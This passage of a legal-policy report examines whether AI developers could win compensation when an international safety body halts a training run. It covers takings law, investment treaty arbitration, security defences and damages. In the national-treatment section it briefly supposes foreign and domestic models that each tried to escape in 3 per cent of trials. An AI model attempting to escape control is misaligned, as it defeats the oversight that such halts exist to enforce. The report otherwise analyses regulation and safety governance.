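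A contract protects a developer much better than a takings claim does. In a case about used nuclear fuel, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims rejected a utility's takings theory, but the utility had already established that the government was liable for breaking their contract. A developer that wants compensation for a halt would therefore do well to get a written promise from its government before starting the run.

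### What property the developer would have lost

Chips are property, and the developer or its cloud provider still has them after a halt. They can do other work if the order covers only one run, but if it covers the whole cluster, the owner loses part of their useful life. Thirty idle days are about 2 per cent of an assumed four-year life. American courts have rarely found a regulatory taking where the owner lost less than half of the property's value.

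This calculation treats the cluster as the property. The developer would prefer to count only the run, because it would then have lost all use of that property for thirty days. Landowners make the same argument about parcels. In *Florida Rock*, a mining company could not get a permit to extract limestone from 98 acres of a 1,560-acre tract, and the parties disputed which area counted as the property. *Tahoe-Sierra* makes it difficult to count only the thirty days, but that case was about land, which can be as useful after a moratorium as before. Chips wear out and become obsolete, and a halt as long as the Tahoe moratorium would use up two-thirds of a chip's four-year life.

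A partly trained model probably also counts as property. Musser notes that the law can protect model weights as trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause covers trade secrets. After a halt, the developer still has the model and its weights are still secret, so the developer would have to claim for the model's lost usefulness. The claim would be much stronger if the body published the weights or passed them to a rival.

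Expected profit is the weakest basis for a claim. In *Florida Rock*, as reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter (1986), the Federal Circuit said that a regulation can severely damage an owner's hopes of profit without being a taking. Courts consider lost profits when they assess the economic impact on other property, but they do not normally treat a company's chance of being first to market as property.

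### Thirty days and no end date

Recent legal writing offers only indirect guidance on halts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licensing for AI models but concentrates on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. Musser writes mainly about rules that force companies to disclose trade secrets, as does Hattingh in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). Both discuss Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secrets, and the company appealed.

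Hattingh's discussion of expectations also applies to halts. He argues that when xAI developed its methods, AI regulation was so new that the company could not reasonably assume none would follow. The Federal Circuit said much the same about nuclear power. A developer could answer that an approved run is different from Barnwell, because Allied-General never had permission to operate its plant. This answer would be strongest if the approval set out when the body could stop the run. It would be weaker if the treaty let the body pause any run it found worrisome, because the developer would have known of that risk from the start.

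The table applies the three factors to the illustrative run, assuming that the order leaves all its chips idle.

| Factor | 30-day halt | Halt with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | $216 million in chip time, about 2 per cent of a four-year chip life | Half the chips' life after two years |
| Expectations | Any supervised developer should expect short safety stops | A better claim if the body approved the run and reserved only limited powers to stop it |
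| Character of the action | Temporary regulation in an apparent emergency | Harder to call temporary or urgent as time passes |
| Likely result | No taking | Uncertain, but the government would have the advantage if the danger remained credible |

A restriction of eighteen days, like the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, would be an even weaker case than the 30-day halt.

A halt that lasts until the body thinks it is safe to proceed may also never produce a final decision, and Allied-General lost partly because it did not have one. To get one, the developer should apply to resume, submit new test results and ask for a written refusal. If the authorities do not answer, it can rely on the 1979 warning about open-ended moratoria, but it may first have to ask another court to force a decision.

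A claim over a mistaken halt would have the best chance of success. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of about $78,000 to turkey farmers whose healthy flock was covered by a bird flu quarantine. The farmers could no longer sell the eggs for hatching and had to send the birds to slaughter. A developer covered by a halt on a whole class of runs could make a similar argument if it could prove that its model was harmless.

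Musser recommends that AI laws include their own procedure for compensation claims. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent pesticide companies to arbitration before they could sue. By contrast, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that forced companies to reveal their ingredients and offered no compensation. Musser also notes that the government sometimes need not pay for property it takes in an emergency. That exception might cover the first days of a halt, but it would be difficult to apply to a halt that lasted a year.

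### When the order comes from an international body

The Constitution still binds the United States when it carries out a treaty. If American officials enforce a halt under an American law, a court would probably treat the enforcement as the government's own act. The treaty could still weaken a developer's claim if the run started after ratification, because the developer would have known that a halt was possible.

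The developer's position is worse if the international body switches off the chips itself. The Federal Circuit's *Erosion Victims of Lake Superior Regulation v. U.S.* (1987) concerned a commission that the United States and Canada had created to manage their shared waters. In 1973, after floods on the lower Great Lakes, the U.S. government asked the commission to hold back more water in Lake Superior. Landowners on the lake's American shore later sued the United States over erosion and flooding.

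The court held that the United States can owe compensation for an international organisation's acts, but only if its own involvement was "direct and substantial". Whether it meets that test depends on what the government did and how much it benefited. The owners lost because the treaty gave the commission the final say, even though the government had negotiated the treaty and requested the change, and an American official had supervised the closing of the gates.

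Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States would be much more closely involved, through its inspectors and its veto. A developer could argue that the US government had chosen to let the halt continue. The government would answer that failing to use a veto is different from ordering the halt.

Congress can settle the question in advance, as it did for chemical weapons inspections. Under section 6713 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, companies can sue the United States if staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons take their property, and the government cannot plead immunity. A company must give a year's notice before suing, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the United States has to pay, it tries to recover the money from those responsible, and can sue a foreign state whose national acted on that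 state's instructions.

The law is mainly about inspectors who leak trade secrets, and it does not make every costly inspection a taking. A similar law for AI would give developers a defendant that can pay, but they would still have to satisfy the *Penn Central* factors. If Congress wanted to compensate developers for ordinary mistaken halts, it would have to provide for that explicitly.

### China and the European Union

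Under China's State Compensation Law, an authority that unlawfully orders a business to suspend operations must pay its necessary recurring expenses during the suspension. A developer could argue that these include wages and the rent on its chips, but it could not expect to recover lost profits. If the authority acted lawfully, the Administrative Licensing Law might help, because it requires compensation when an authority withdraws a valid licence in the public interest, but the developer's approval to train would have to count as a licence. A larger obstacle is that Chinese courts do not hear administrative suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and the government could say that enforcing an AI treaty is such an act.

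Member states of the European Union differ on whether a government must compensate the developer. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all of them and requires a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. A state that only restricts how a company uses its property does not always have to pay compensation. German law would probably treat a halt as a restriction of this kind, since the Constitutional Court did not regard the early closure of nuclear reactors as expropriation.

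France has a rule that fits mistaken halts unusually well. In 1938 its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the state to compensate the dairy company La Fleurette after Parliament banned the company's cream substitute to protect milk producers. Nobody had shown that the product was harmful. In 1966 the court extended this principle to losses caused by treaties. The claimant must show that the loss is serious and falls on only a few people, and the treaty and the law approving it must not have excluded compensation. A French developer whose run was one of a handful halted worldwide might meet those conditions. The two superintelligence drafts do not exclude compensation, although a court might infer an exclusion from their purpose of preventing a catastrophe.

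## Claims by foreign investors under investment treaties

Foreign investors have a route to compensation that domestic developers lack. Under an investment treaty, an investor from one member state can sue the other state directly before an arbitral tribunal. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) reports that there are more than 2,500 such treaties. The defendant would be the host state, because the international body would not be a party to these treaties. A claim would do little to restart the run, since tribunals mostly award money, usually years later.

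### From notice to award

The investor sends the state a notice of dispute. Many treaties then require a few months of negotiation before the investor can file a request for arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. The state often argues that the tribunal has no power to hear the case, and the tribunal may rule on that objection first. The two sides then exchange written arguments and documents, and the tribunal holds a hearing and issues its award.

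The losing party can ask for annulment on narrow grounds, such as a serious breach of procedure, but rarely succeeds. By the end of 2025, ICSID committees had annulled 26 of 523 awards in whole or in part, according to ICSID (2026). ICSID arbitrations last 47 months on average from registration to conclusion; 8 per cent end within a year, and 15 per cent take more than six years. The sample timetable for a halt appeal ends on day 35, so an average arbitration would last about forty times as long. Tribunals can order interim measures, but they seldom tell a state to suspend a safety rule.

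There is no official average for what the parties spend on a case, but Allen & Overy's *Key Findings in 2021 Empirical Study* (2021) gives a mean of $6.4 million for investors and $4.7 million for states, plus about $0.95 million for the tribunal. The total, roughly $12 million, is less than the cost of two days of chip time on the illustrative run, so the expense of suing is unlikely to deter a large developer.

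The odds of winning damages are a bigger concern. In the year to June 2026, ICSID tribunals upheld at least part of the claim in 37 per cent of the cases they decided, and 70 per cent of decided cases ended without damages, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). A single year covers few cases, and the long-run share without damages is 55 per cent. Successful investors also tend to receive far less than they asked for. Between 2015 and 2024, the average claim was $981.8 million and the average award to a successful investor was $230 million, according to *Energy supply and extractives* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency.

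An investor that wins is more likely to collect than the cholera victims who sued the UN were. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that Spain and Zimbabwe could not use state immunity to stop English courts from registering ICSID awards against them, as Mondaq's *State Immunity And ICSID Awards* explains. The ruling left in place the separate immunity that protects state property from seizure, so a determined government can still slow collection.

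### Who could claim, and under which treaty

A claimant needs an investment in the host state and an investment treaty between that state and its home state. The foreign owner of a data centre or the chips inside it should easily meet the first condition. Foreign shareholders in a local developer can often claim too, because most treaties list shares as protected investments. In *Barcelona Traction*, which was not a treaty claim of this kind, the International Court of Justice did not let the shareholders' government claim on their behalf.

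A foreign developer that only rents chips is in a weaker position. Lightfoot and colleagues describe a common test under which an investment involves a contribution of money or other assets, some duration, risk and, in ICSID cases, a contribution to the host state's economy. A ten-year lease with local staff would probably qualify, but a three-month cloud contract signed and managed from abroad might look more like buying a service. Lightfoot and colleagues add that no tribunal has decided whether data alone can be an investment. A half-trained model stored on somebody else's chips would raise a similar question.

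The second condition excludes many of the most likely claimants, because the United States and China appear to have no investment treaty with each other. The two governments negotiated one for years but never concluded it. The table shows the position for some other pairs of states.

| States | Investor-state arbitration under a treaty |
|---|---|
| United States and the Emirates | No |
| United States and Britain, France, Germany or Japan | No |
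| United States and Canada | No new claims since 2023 |
| United States and South Korea | Yes, under their free trade agreement |
| China and Canada, the Netherlands or Sweden | Yes |
| China and Britain | Only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation |
| The Emirates and Britain, France or Germany | Yes |

An American company training a model in the Emirates would therefore have no claim of its own, but it might gain one by owning the data centre through a British or French subsidiary. It would have to set up this ownership well before any dispute. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when the dispute was already foreseeable.

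Investors from one European Union country can no longer count on treaty arbitration against another EU country. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such arbitration is incompatible with EU law, so a Swedish developer whose training run was halted in Germany would struggle to enforce an award anywhere in the EU.

### Indirect expropriation

A halt leaves the chips and the model with their owner, so the investor would have to show indirect expropriation, meaning that the halt destroyed most of the investment's value or use. The five cases in the table concern measures that stopped or restricted a business without seizing it.

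| Case | What the state did | Sum claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000) | Banned exports of toxic waste from November 1995 to February 1997 | About $20 million | C$6.05 million plus interest, awarded in 2002 |
| *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) | Refused to renew a landfill's permit | $52 million | $5.5 million plus interest |
| *Methanex v. United States* (2005) | Banned a petrol additive in California | $970 million | Nothing; the company paid about $4 million in costs |
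| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) | Required larger health warnings and limited each cigarette brand to one version | About $22 million | Nothing; the company paid $7 million towards Uruguay's costs |
| *Vattenfall v. Germany* (settled 2021) | Permanently closed two nuclear reactors | About €4.7 billion | €1.425 billion by settlement |

*Tecmed* is the most useful precedent for a developer. Tecmed, a Spanish company, had bought a hazardous waste landfill near the Mexican city of Hermosillo, where local people campaigned to have it closed. In 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit, citing breaches of the operating rules. The tribunal found the breaches minor and thought the agency had acted mainly because of the protests. There was no emergency or serious danger, and the tribunal held that permanently depriving the company of all use of the site was out of proportion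 to the problem. A developer could use this reasoning if its approval lapsed after a public outcry and there was no alarming test result.

S.D. Myers, an Ohio company, wanted to treat Canadian waste containing PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Canada closed the border to such waste for about fifteen months. The tribunal found no expropriation because the ban had only delayed the company's opportunity and Canada had gained nothing from it. An expropriation claim over a 30-day halt would almost certainly fail for the same reasons. But the tribunal left open whether a temporary measure could sometimes be an expropriation, and an AI developer could argue that a long delay makes its model worthless.

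In *Methanex*, a Canadian producer of methanol, an ingredient of the banned additive, lost its claim because California had acted for a public purpose, followed a proper procedure and not discriminated. The tribunal made an exception for cases in which the government had specifically promised an investor that it would not regulate. A written promise not to stop the run except on listed grounds would therefore help a developer here too, much more than official encouragement of the kind Allied-General relied on.

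Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay failed partly because the company's local business was still profitable. The tribunal also treated the tobacco rules as a valid use of the state's power to protect public health, so Uruguay owed no compensation. A real safety halt looks more like these rules than like the Mexican permit decision, at least while the danger remains credible.

Recent treaties make it harder for foreign investors to win compensation for a halt. According to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*, about 70 per cent of the investment protection treaties signed since 2021 exclude general regulatory measures from indirect expropriation, and 75 per cent have a public policy exception. These provisions would not help states in most disputes for some time, because 85 per cent of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier. An order halting one named training run may also fall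 outside an exclusion for general measures.

### Vattenfall and the 2021 settlement

Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, operated the Brunsbüttel and Krümmel reactors in northern Germany. Technical faults had kept both out of service for most of the time since 2007, and the 2011 phase-out law closed them permanently. In 2012 Vattenfall filed an ICSID claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protected foreign energy investments. RWE and E.ON could not bring such a claim against Germany because they were German companies.

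The arbitration had run for almost nine years when the government and four utilities announced a settlement in March 2021. Germany agreed to pay the utilities about €2.43 billion, and they dropped their claims.

| Company | Payment | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1.425 billion | Electricity it could no longer produce |
| RWE | €880 million | Mostly electricity it could no longer produce |
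| EnBW | €80 million | Investments made in reliance on longer reactor lifetimes |
| E.ON | €42.5 million | Investments made in reliance on longer reactor lifetimes |

The tribunal never ruled on whether Germany had breached the treaty. Pressure from the arbitration may have increased the total, but the Constitutional Court had already required Germany to compensate for the same two kinds of loss, and the domestic companies were also paid. The payments are therefore better evidence of what German constitutional law required than of what an investment tribunal would have awarded.

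The settlement compensated for the permanent closures under the phase-out law. It did not cover the three-month moratorium of 2011, which included the unlawful order to shut Biblis and is closer to a training halt than the permanent closures are.

### Fair and equitable treatment

A developer would often do better to base its claim on how the state treated it than on how much value it lost. The fair and equitable treatment standard forbids arbitrary, opaque or grossly unfair conduct, and Lightfoot and colleagues expect it to be central in technology disputes. An investor can invoke the standard even if its investment was not destroyed, so it could apply to a halt of a few weeks.

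Tecmed won on this ground too. The tribunal said an investor should be able to know the rules in advance and expect the state to apply them consistently. The Mexican agency had never clearly warned the company that it could lose the permit for its breaches. Later tribunals have often considered the *Tecmed* standard too generous to investors, because few governments are always consistent. Some treaties also limit the standard to the minimum treatment that customary international law requires. A state breaches that minimum only by conduct such as flagrant discrimination or a complete lack of due process.

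A halt order that gives no reasons is open to challenge even under the narrower reading of the standard. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a law firm's survey, suggests that the standard may be particularly relevant where a state restricts AI without public justification. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 would have been open to that objection if it had been sent to a foreign company protected by an investment treaty.

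The host state could lose an investor's claim because it had no evidence to produce, like the EU in the second Kadi case. It could reduce this risk by refusing to enforce a halt until the international body gave its reasons, but only if the AI treaty allowed it to wait.

A written approval also creates expectations for the investor. A new and worrying test result would usually justify going back on the approval, but a change of government would not.

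### National treatment

National treatment requires a state to treat foreign investors no less favourably than its own in similar circumstances. S.D. Myers won mainly on this point. Canada's environment minister had told Parliament that Canadians should dispose of Canadian PCBs, and the export ban protected the company's Canadian competitors. The tribunal accepted that Canada could legitimately want to keep its own disposal industry, but found that it could have done so by subsidising Canadian firms or giving them government contracts, without shutting out S.D. Myers.

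The choice of comparison can decide such a case. Methanex argued that California had favoured American producers of ethanol, a rival fuel additive, but the tribunal compared Methanex with American methanol producers, which had suffered from the ban in the same way. For a training halt, the right comparison is probably with domestic runs that use similar amounts of compute and give similar results in the same tests. If a foreign model and a domestic one each tried to escape in 3 per cent of trials, a state that stopped only the foreign run would need a good explanation.

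The host state could argue that the body chose which run to stop, but that defence would fail if the state had a say in the decision. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States could veto a halt on an American developer and let a similar halt on a South Korean company in Texas go ahead. The Korean company could then sue under the free trade agreement between the two countries, with the veto as its best evidence.

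Investors in Coupang, an American online retailer that operates in South Korea, are already preparing a similar claim under the same agreement. According to White & Case, they say South Korea punished Coupang's subsidiary for a data breach more harshly than it punished comparable Korean and Chinese companies.

### The national security defence

Many treaties let a state protect its essential security interests even if this harms an investor. Two claims against India show that the outcome can depend heavily on how this exception is worded and which arbitrators interpret it.

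In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, leased capacity on two planned satellites from Antrix, which the Indian state owns. The government had the contract annulled in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for the armed forces and other public services. Shareholders based in Mauritius sued under one treaty and Deutsche Telekom under another.

A majority of the *Devas* tribunal accepted part of India's security defence. It attributed 60 per cent of the termination to security interests and held that the other 40 per cent was expropriation, because some of the spectrum was for civil uses. In 2020 it awarded $111 million plus interest. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the defence and awarded about $93 million plus interest. The treaty with Mauritius exempted measures "directed to" protecting security, whereas the treaty with Germany exempted them only so far as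 they were "necessary", and the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal did not think India had needed to annul the contract. India has resisted paying both awards.

Suppose a 30-day halt cost $216 million in chip time, and a tribunal applying the *Devas* approach found that the host state had acted 60 per cent for safety and 40 per cent to help a domestic competitor. The state would owe compensation for 40 per cent of the loss, or $86.4 million. Under the stricter German wording, it might owe compensation for the full $216 million if a limit on further compute would have dealt with the danger.

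Tribunals can also limit the defence to a particular period. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the arbitrators excused Argentina's treatment of gas companies for about seventeen months of its economic crisis, but not before or after. Other tribunals hearing claims from the same crisis refused to excuse Argentina at all. A host state could have a good defence for the first weeks of a halt but lose it once independent experts found the model harmless.

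In *Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020), the tribunal gave Canada considerable latitude over a decision to stop a foreign investor from taking control of a mobile phone company. Some newer treaties go further and allow any measure a state itself "considers necessary" for its security. A tribunal can then do little more than check whether the state acted in good faith.

### Huawei, Nexperia and Hikvision

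Three recent disputes should show how these rules apply to technology and security, but none has produced a public award so far.

Sweden's telecoms regulator barred the Chinese company Huawei from supplying equipment for 5G networks in 2020, after warnings from the security service. An appeals court upheld the ban in June 2022 (Mukherjee, 2022). By then Huawei had filed its *Request for Arbitration* under the treaty between China and Sweden. In April 2023 the tribunal refused to hear Sweden's objections separately (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 3*, 2023). *Procedural Order No. 8* (ICSID, 2024) records a hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024. There appears to be no award more than four and a half years after Huawei filed.

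In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6*, the tribunal found that the European Commission had a significant interest in the case because it had led the development of EU network security policies that formed part of the dispute. If an investor sued a state for enforcing a halt, an AI body could ask to make a submission on the same basis, which would let it explain the danger without becoming a defendant.

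The Dutch dispute involves more money. In September 2025 the Netherlands used an old emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to control decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that technology and production would move to China. It suspended the order that November after talks involving China and the United States, but did not revoke it, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). Wingtech puts the damage to itself and its investors at more than $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*.

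Legal experts doubt that Wingtech could recover the full amount, partly because expropriation and causation would be hard to prove. A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive in a case brought by other managers. In February 2026 the court kept the suspension in place and ordered an investigation into the company's management (Chen and Wang, 2026, *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands*). China's export restrictions also disrupted Nexperia's business. Wingtech would have to separate the losses caused by the minister from those caused by the court and the Chinese government. A halted developer could face the same difficulty if the international body stopped its run, the host state closed the building and the cloud company then ended the lease.

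Sources disagree about how far Wingtech's treaty claim has progressed. White & Case mention a notice of dispute, whereas Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* says Wingtech has reportedly filed a notice of arbitration. In the Netherlands, Nexperia has sued Wingtech, its own Chinese arm and its suspended chief executive for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

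In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to close its Canadian business on national security grounds. The company challenged the order in the Federal Court and threatened a claim under the investment treaty between Canada and China. The claim may fail because the treaty appears to exclude from arbitration Canada's decisions on whether to permit an investment after a national security review. Hikvision might answer that the exclusion covers only the approval of new investments, not the closure of an existing business.

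### When the state says it had to obey

A host state sued over a halt would likely argue that the AI treaty left it no choice. No tribunal has ruled on this argument in a case involving an international AI body, but EU member states have had many occasions to make the same argument about EU law.

In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), the tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible merely for complying with a binding decision of an EU institution. Hungary had ended a long-term electricity contract with a Belgian-owned power station after the European Commission decided that such contracts involved illegal state aid. But the EU was itself a party to the Energy Charter Treaty, so an investor could in principle have brought a claim against the EU. Nobody could sue an AI body that halted a training run, so a tribunal might be less willing to let the host state pass responsibility to it.

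In *Micula v. Romania* (2013), a tribunal found Romania in breach for withdrawing tax incentives from Swedish investors four years early, even though it did so to join the EU, which objected to them. The tribunal accepted that this aim was reasonable, but the investors had relied on the incentives and Romania had not told them in time that the scheme would end early. The tribunal awarded them about $250 million with interest. The European Commission then decided that paying the award would itself be illegal state aid, which left Romania with two incompatible obligations. An AI treaty that forbade members to compensate halted developers could cause the same kind of conflict.

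In *S.D. Myers*, Canada relied on the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which it said favoured disposing of PCBs at home. The tribunal replied that the Convention also allowed cross-border shipments under a suitable agreement, and that a state with several equally effective options should choose the one that restricts trade least. General wording in an AI treaty would probably protect a state no better. A specific order to stop one run by midnight would protect it more, because the state would have no other option.

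The state could still use the body's order as evidence that the danger was real. In the Uruguayan tobacco case, the tribunal relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and did not expect a small country to repeat the scientific research behind it. A host state without its own AI testers would want the same treatment. Its argument would be stronger if the body had published its test results than if it had only called them "worrisome".

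### Three ways to draft around the problem

The superintelligence drafts do not address investment treaties, so negotiators would have to add any protection for host states. They have at least three options, all of which exist in some form elsewhere.

A carve-out would bar investor-state claims over measures that a halt order requires. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, lets its members bar such claims over tobacco controls. A broad carve-out would also shield a host state from claims if it enforced an order brutally or used it as an excuse to seize the chips. Limiting the carve-out to measures that the order "strictly requires" would still allow investors to bring claims over such abuses.

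A priority clause would make the AI treaty prevail over an investment treaty where the two conflict. The North American Free Trade Agreement had such a clause for several environmental treaties, and the UN Charter gives priority to members' obligations under it. But a tribunal may find no conflict in the case of a halt, because a state can obey an order to stop a run and also compensate the investor. The clause would therefore have to say expressly that enforcing a halt creates no duty to pay under any other treaty.

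The third option is exclusive recourse, under which developers could bring claims only before the body's own panel. This would avoid contradictory rulings like those over India's satellites, and the panel could work much faster than an investment tribunal. But because investors would lose access to investment tribunals, this option would be hard to defend unless the panel could award compensation and was independent of the officials who ordered the halt.

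None of these clauses would bind a state that stayed outside the AI treaty. If the Netherlands joined and China did not, Chinese investors would keep their rights under the existing investment treaty between the two countries. The Netherlands could not end those rights quickly by terminating the investment treaty, because most such treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after termination. The two countries could agree to end that protection as well, as most EU members did in 2020 for the treaties among themselves, but China would have little reason to agree.

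Investors may also be able to claim better terms from another treaty. Many investment treaties have a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment as good as that given to investors from any other country. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that such a clause can in principle import consent to arbitration from a different treaty, according to Mondaq's *Swedish Supreme Court*. An investor could therefore use the clause to avoid a carve-out in one treaty by relying on a second treaty that lacks it. The AI treaty should expressly exclude most-favoured-nation claims.

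### Regulatory chill

Critics of investor-state arbitration say that the threat of claims makes governments reluctant to regulate. New Zealand is a fairly clear example. In 2013 its government said it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging law for tobacco before passing its own, which it did not do until 2016. *Impacts of investment arbitration against Latin America and the Caribbean*, by the campaigning research institute TNI, adds that states spend heavily on their defence even in cases they win.

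The state enforcing a halt order would face the investor's claim, even if other states had voted for the order. A small country with a large foreign data centre could have to defend a billion-dollar case over a danger that its own officials had never assessed. It might ask the body for more evidence, enforce the order slowly or refuse to join the treaty. A delay of even a few days could be dangerous. UNCTAD warns that old investment treaties may constrain governments' ability to regulate in the public interest.

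Defenders reply that tribunals rarely hold governments liable for good-faith safety rules. Methanex and Philip Morris both lost and had to contribute to the other side's costs, and Canada lost to S.D. Myers because it favoured its own industry. On this view, a government that follows a fair procedure and treats foreign and domestic companies alike faces little risk of losing. The prospect of a claim may even improve its decisions. Hesse, for example, might have heard RWE before issuing the Biblis order if it had expected to pay compensation.

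That reply is persuasive for ordinary regulation, where a government can take months to consult and collect evidence, but less so for a halt that officials must enforce overnight on evidence they have not seen. Even a state that eventually wins might wait four years for the result, and its finance ministry may object more to that uncertainty than to the likely cost. A narrow exception for the first weeks of a halt would remove much of the pressure to hesitate, while still letting foreign investors sue if the state kept a run stopped after the body lifted its order.

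## How much a halted developer could claim

A developer that establishes liability still has to prove how much the halt cost it. Its chip bills should support a fairly precise claim. Its estimate of lost sales could be several times larger and much harder to check, so most of the argument would probably be about that estimate.

### Full reparation

International law takes its basic measure of damages from the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case Concerning the Factory at Chorzów* (1928). Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia, and Germany sought compensation for the losses of the company that owned it and the company that ran it. The court held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences" of the illegal act and restore the position that would probably have existed without it. Torres (2021), in *Revisiting the Chorzów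 Factory Standard of Reparation*, notes that this standard has long been central to the international law on wrongful acts.

For a training run, the principle means comparing two timelines, one in which the run finishes on schedule and one in which it stops for thirty days and finishes thirty days late. The damages are the difference between the developer's finances in the two. The developer would have paid for the chips during those thirty days anyway, so the loss arises at the end, when it has to pay for another thirty days to complete the training.

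Full reparation does not cover every loss a claimant alleges. In the Chorzów Factory case, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to count the harm that competition from the factory had allegedly done to one of the companies, because Germany had not proved it and it was too uncertain. Full reparation also applies only to wrongful acts, so a treaty that paid for lawful but mistaken halts would have to say which losses it covered.

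### Idle chips, running contracts and the restart

Idle compute is the easiest loss to prove. A developer that rents its chips has invoices for the price and logs of when the cluster stopped. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so the tribunal must choose how to value the lost time. At the assumed rental price, thirty idle days for 100,000 chips would cost $216 million. If the tribunal instead spread a purchase price of about $31,000 per chip over a four-year life, the loss would be $64 million plus financing costs.

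Fixed commitments are also easy to document, because the contracts state what the developer owes. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, or about $194 million a day, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts the company's planned spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $252 billion "regardless of actual usage".

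A developer could not claim all of this for one halted run. Much of the capacity serves customers, and an order against a single run would not affect it. Rent on the halted chips is the same loss as the idle compute, so the developer could claim it only once. Fixed commitments would add to the claim only where they cover something else, such as data licences or a building that the developer cannot use for other work.

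The contracts may also shift the loss to the chip owner. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, expects disputes over minimum-purchase commitments and over clauses that excuse a party when a change in the law or events outside its control prevent performance.

A developer's right to cancel a contract can also limit its claim. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that either side can end with ninety days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Notice given on the first day of a 30-day halt would not reduce what the developer paid during the halt. But if the halt had no end date, a tribunal might ask why the developer was still paying after day 90.

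Restart costs are usually modest. If the illustrative run lost three hours of training since its last checkpoint and then needed two days of hardware tests, the chip time would cost $15.3 million, which the developer could prove from its logs. Renting extra chips to catch up could cost far more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term capacity helped turn a $974 million operating profit in one quarter into a loss in the next. A developer should be able to recover reasonable spending on extra chips meant to reduce the delay, but a tribunal would want evidence that they could speed up the run.

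### Delayed revenue and a lost lead

A developer whose model reaches the market thirty days late may lose thirty days of sales, or may make the same sales later. If the model's successor also slips by thirty days, the developer still sells the model for as long as it planned and loses mainly interest on the delayed income. If a competitor's release makes the model obsolete on the same date it would have without the delay, the developer loses the thirty days of sales.

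In *S.D. Myers*, the case over Canada's temporary ban on waste exports, the NAFTA tribunal's *Second Partial Award* valued both the net income that the company had lost and the net income that it had received late. Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* puts the claim at $53 million, well above the roughly $20 million that the company first sought. The award of C$6.05 million was worth about 7 per cent of the larger figure. The company already had an operating business, so the tribunal could measure its losses.

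Tribunals are more cautious about awarding expected profits when the product has never been on sale. After prolonged local protests, Peru revoked the decree that allowed the Canadian company Bear Creek to develop a silver mine. The tribunal found an indirect expropriation, as Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) notes. Bear Creek had claimed more than $500 million, based largely on the mine's expected profits, but received about $18 million for what it had spent. The mine was at an early stage and still needed many permits, so the tribunal considered the profit forecast too speculative.

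An investor can win a large award for a project that never operated. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay more than $4 billion, before interest, for refusing a lease for the Reko Diq copper and gold mine. The investor had surveyed the deposit, and copper and gold have world prices. A half-trained model is harder to value because its final abilities are uncertain, competitors may cut their prices before it is ready, and later safety tests may prevent its release.

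An established developer could support its claim by showing how much usage and revenue rose after each of its earlier models was released. A start-up that had never released a model would have no such record and would probably recover only its spending.

Customer contracts provide less support for a claim than their total value suggests. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A developer could show that customers left during the halt, but would struggle to prove that they would otherwise have stayed. A signed contract for the unfinished model would be much better evidence.

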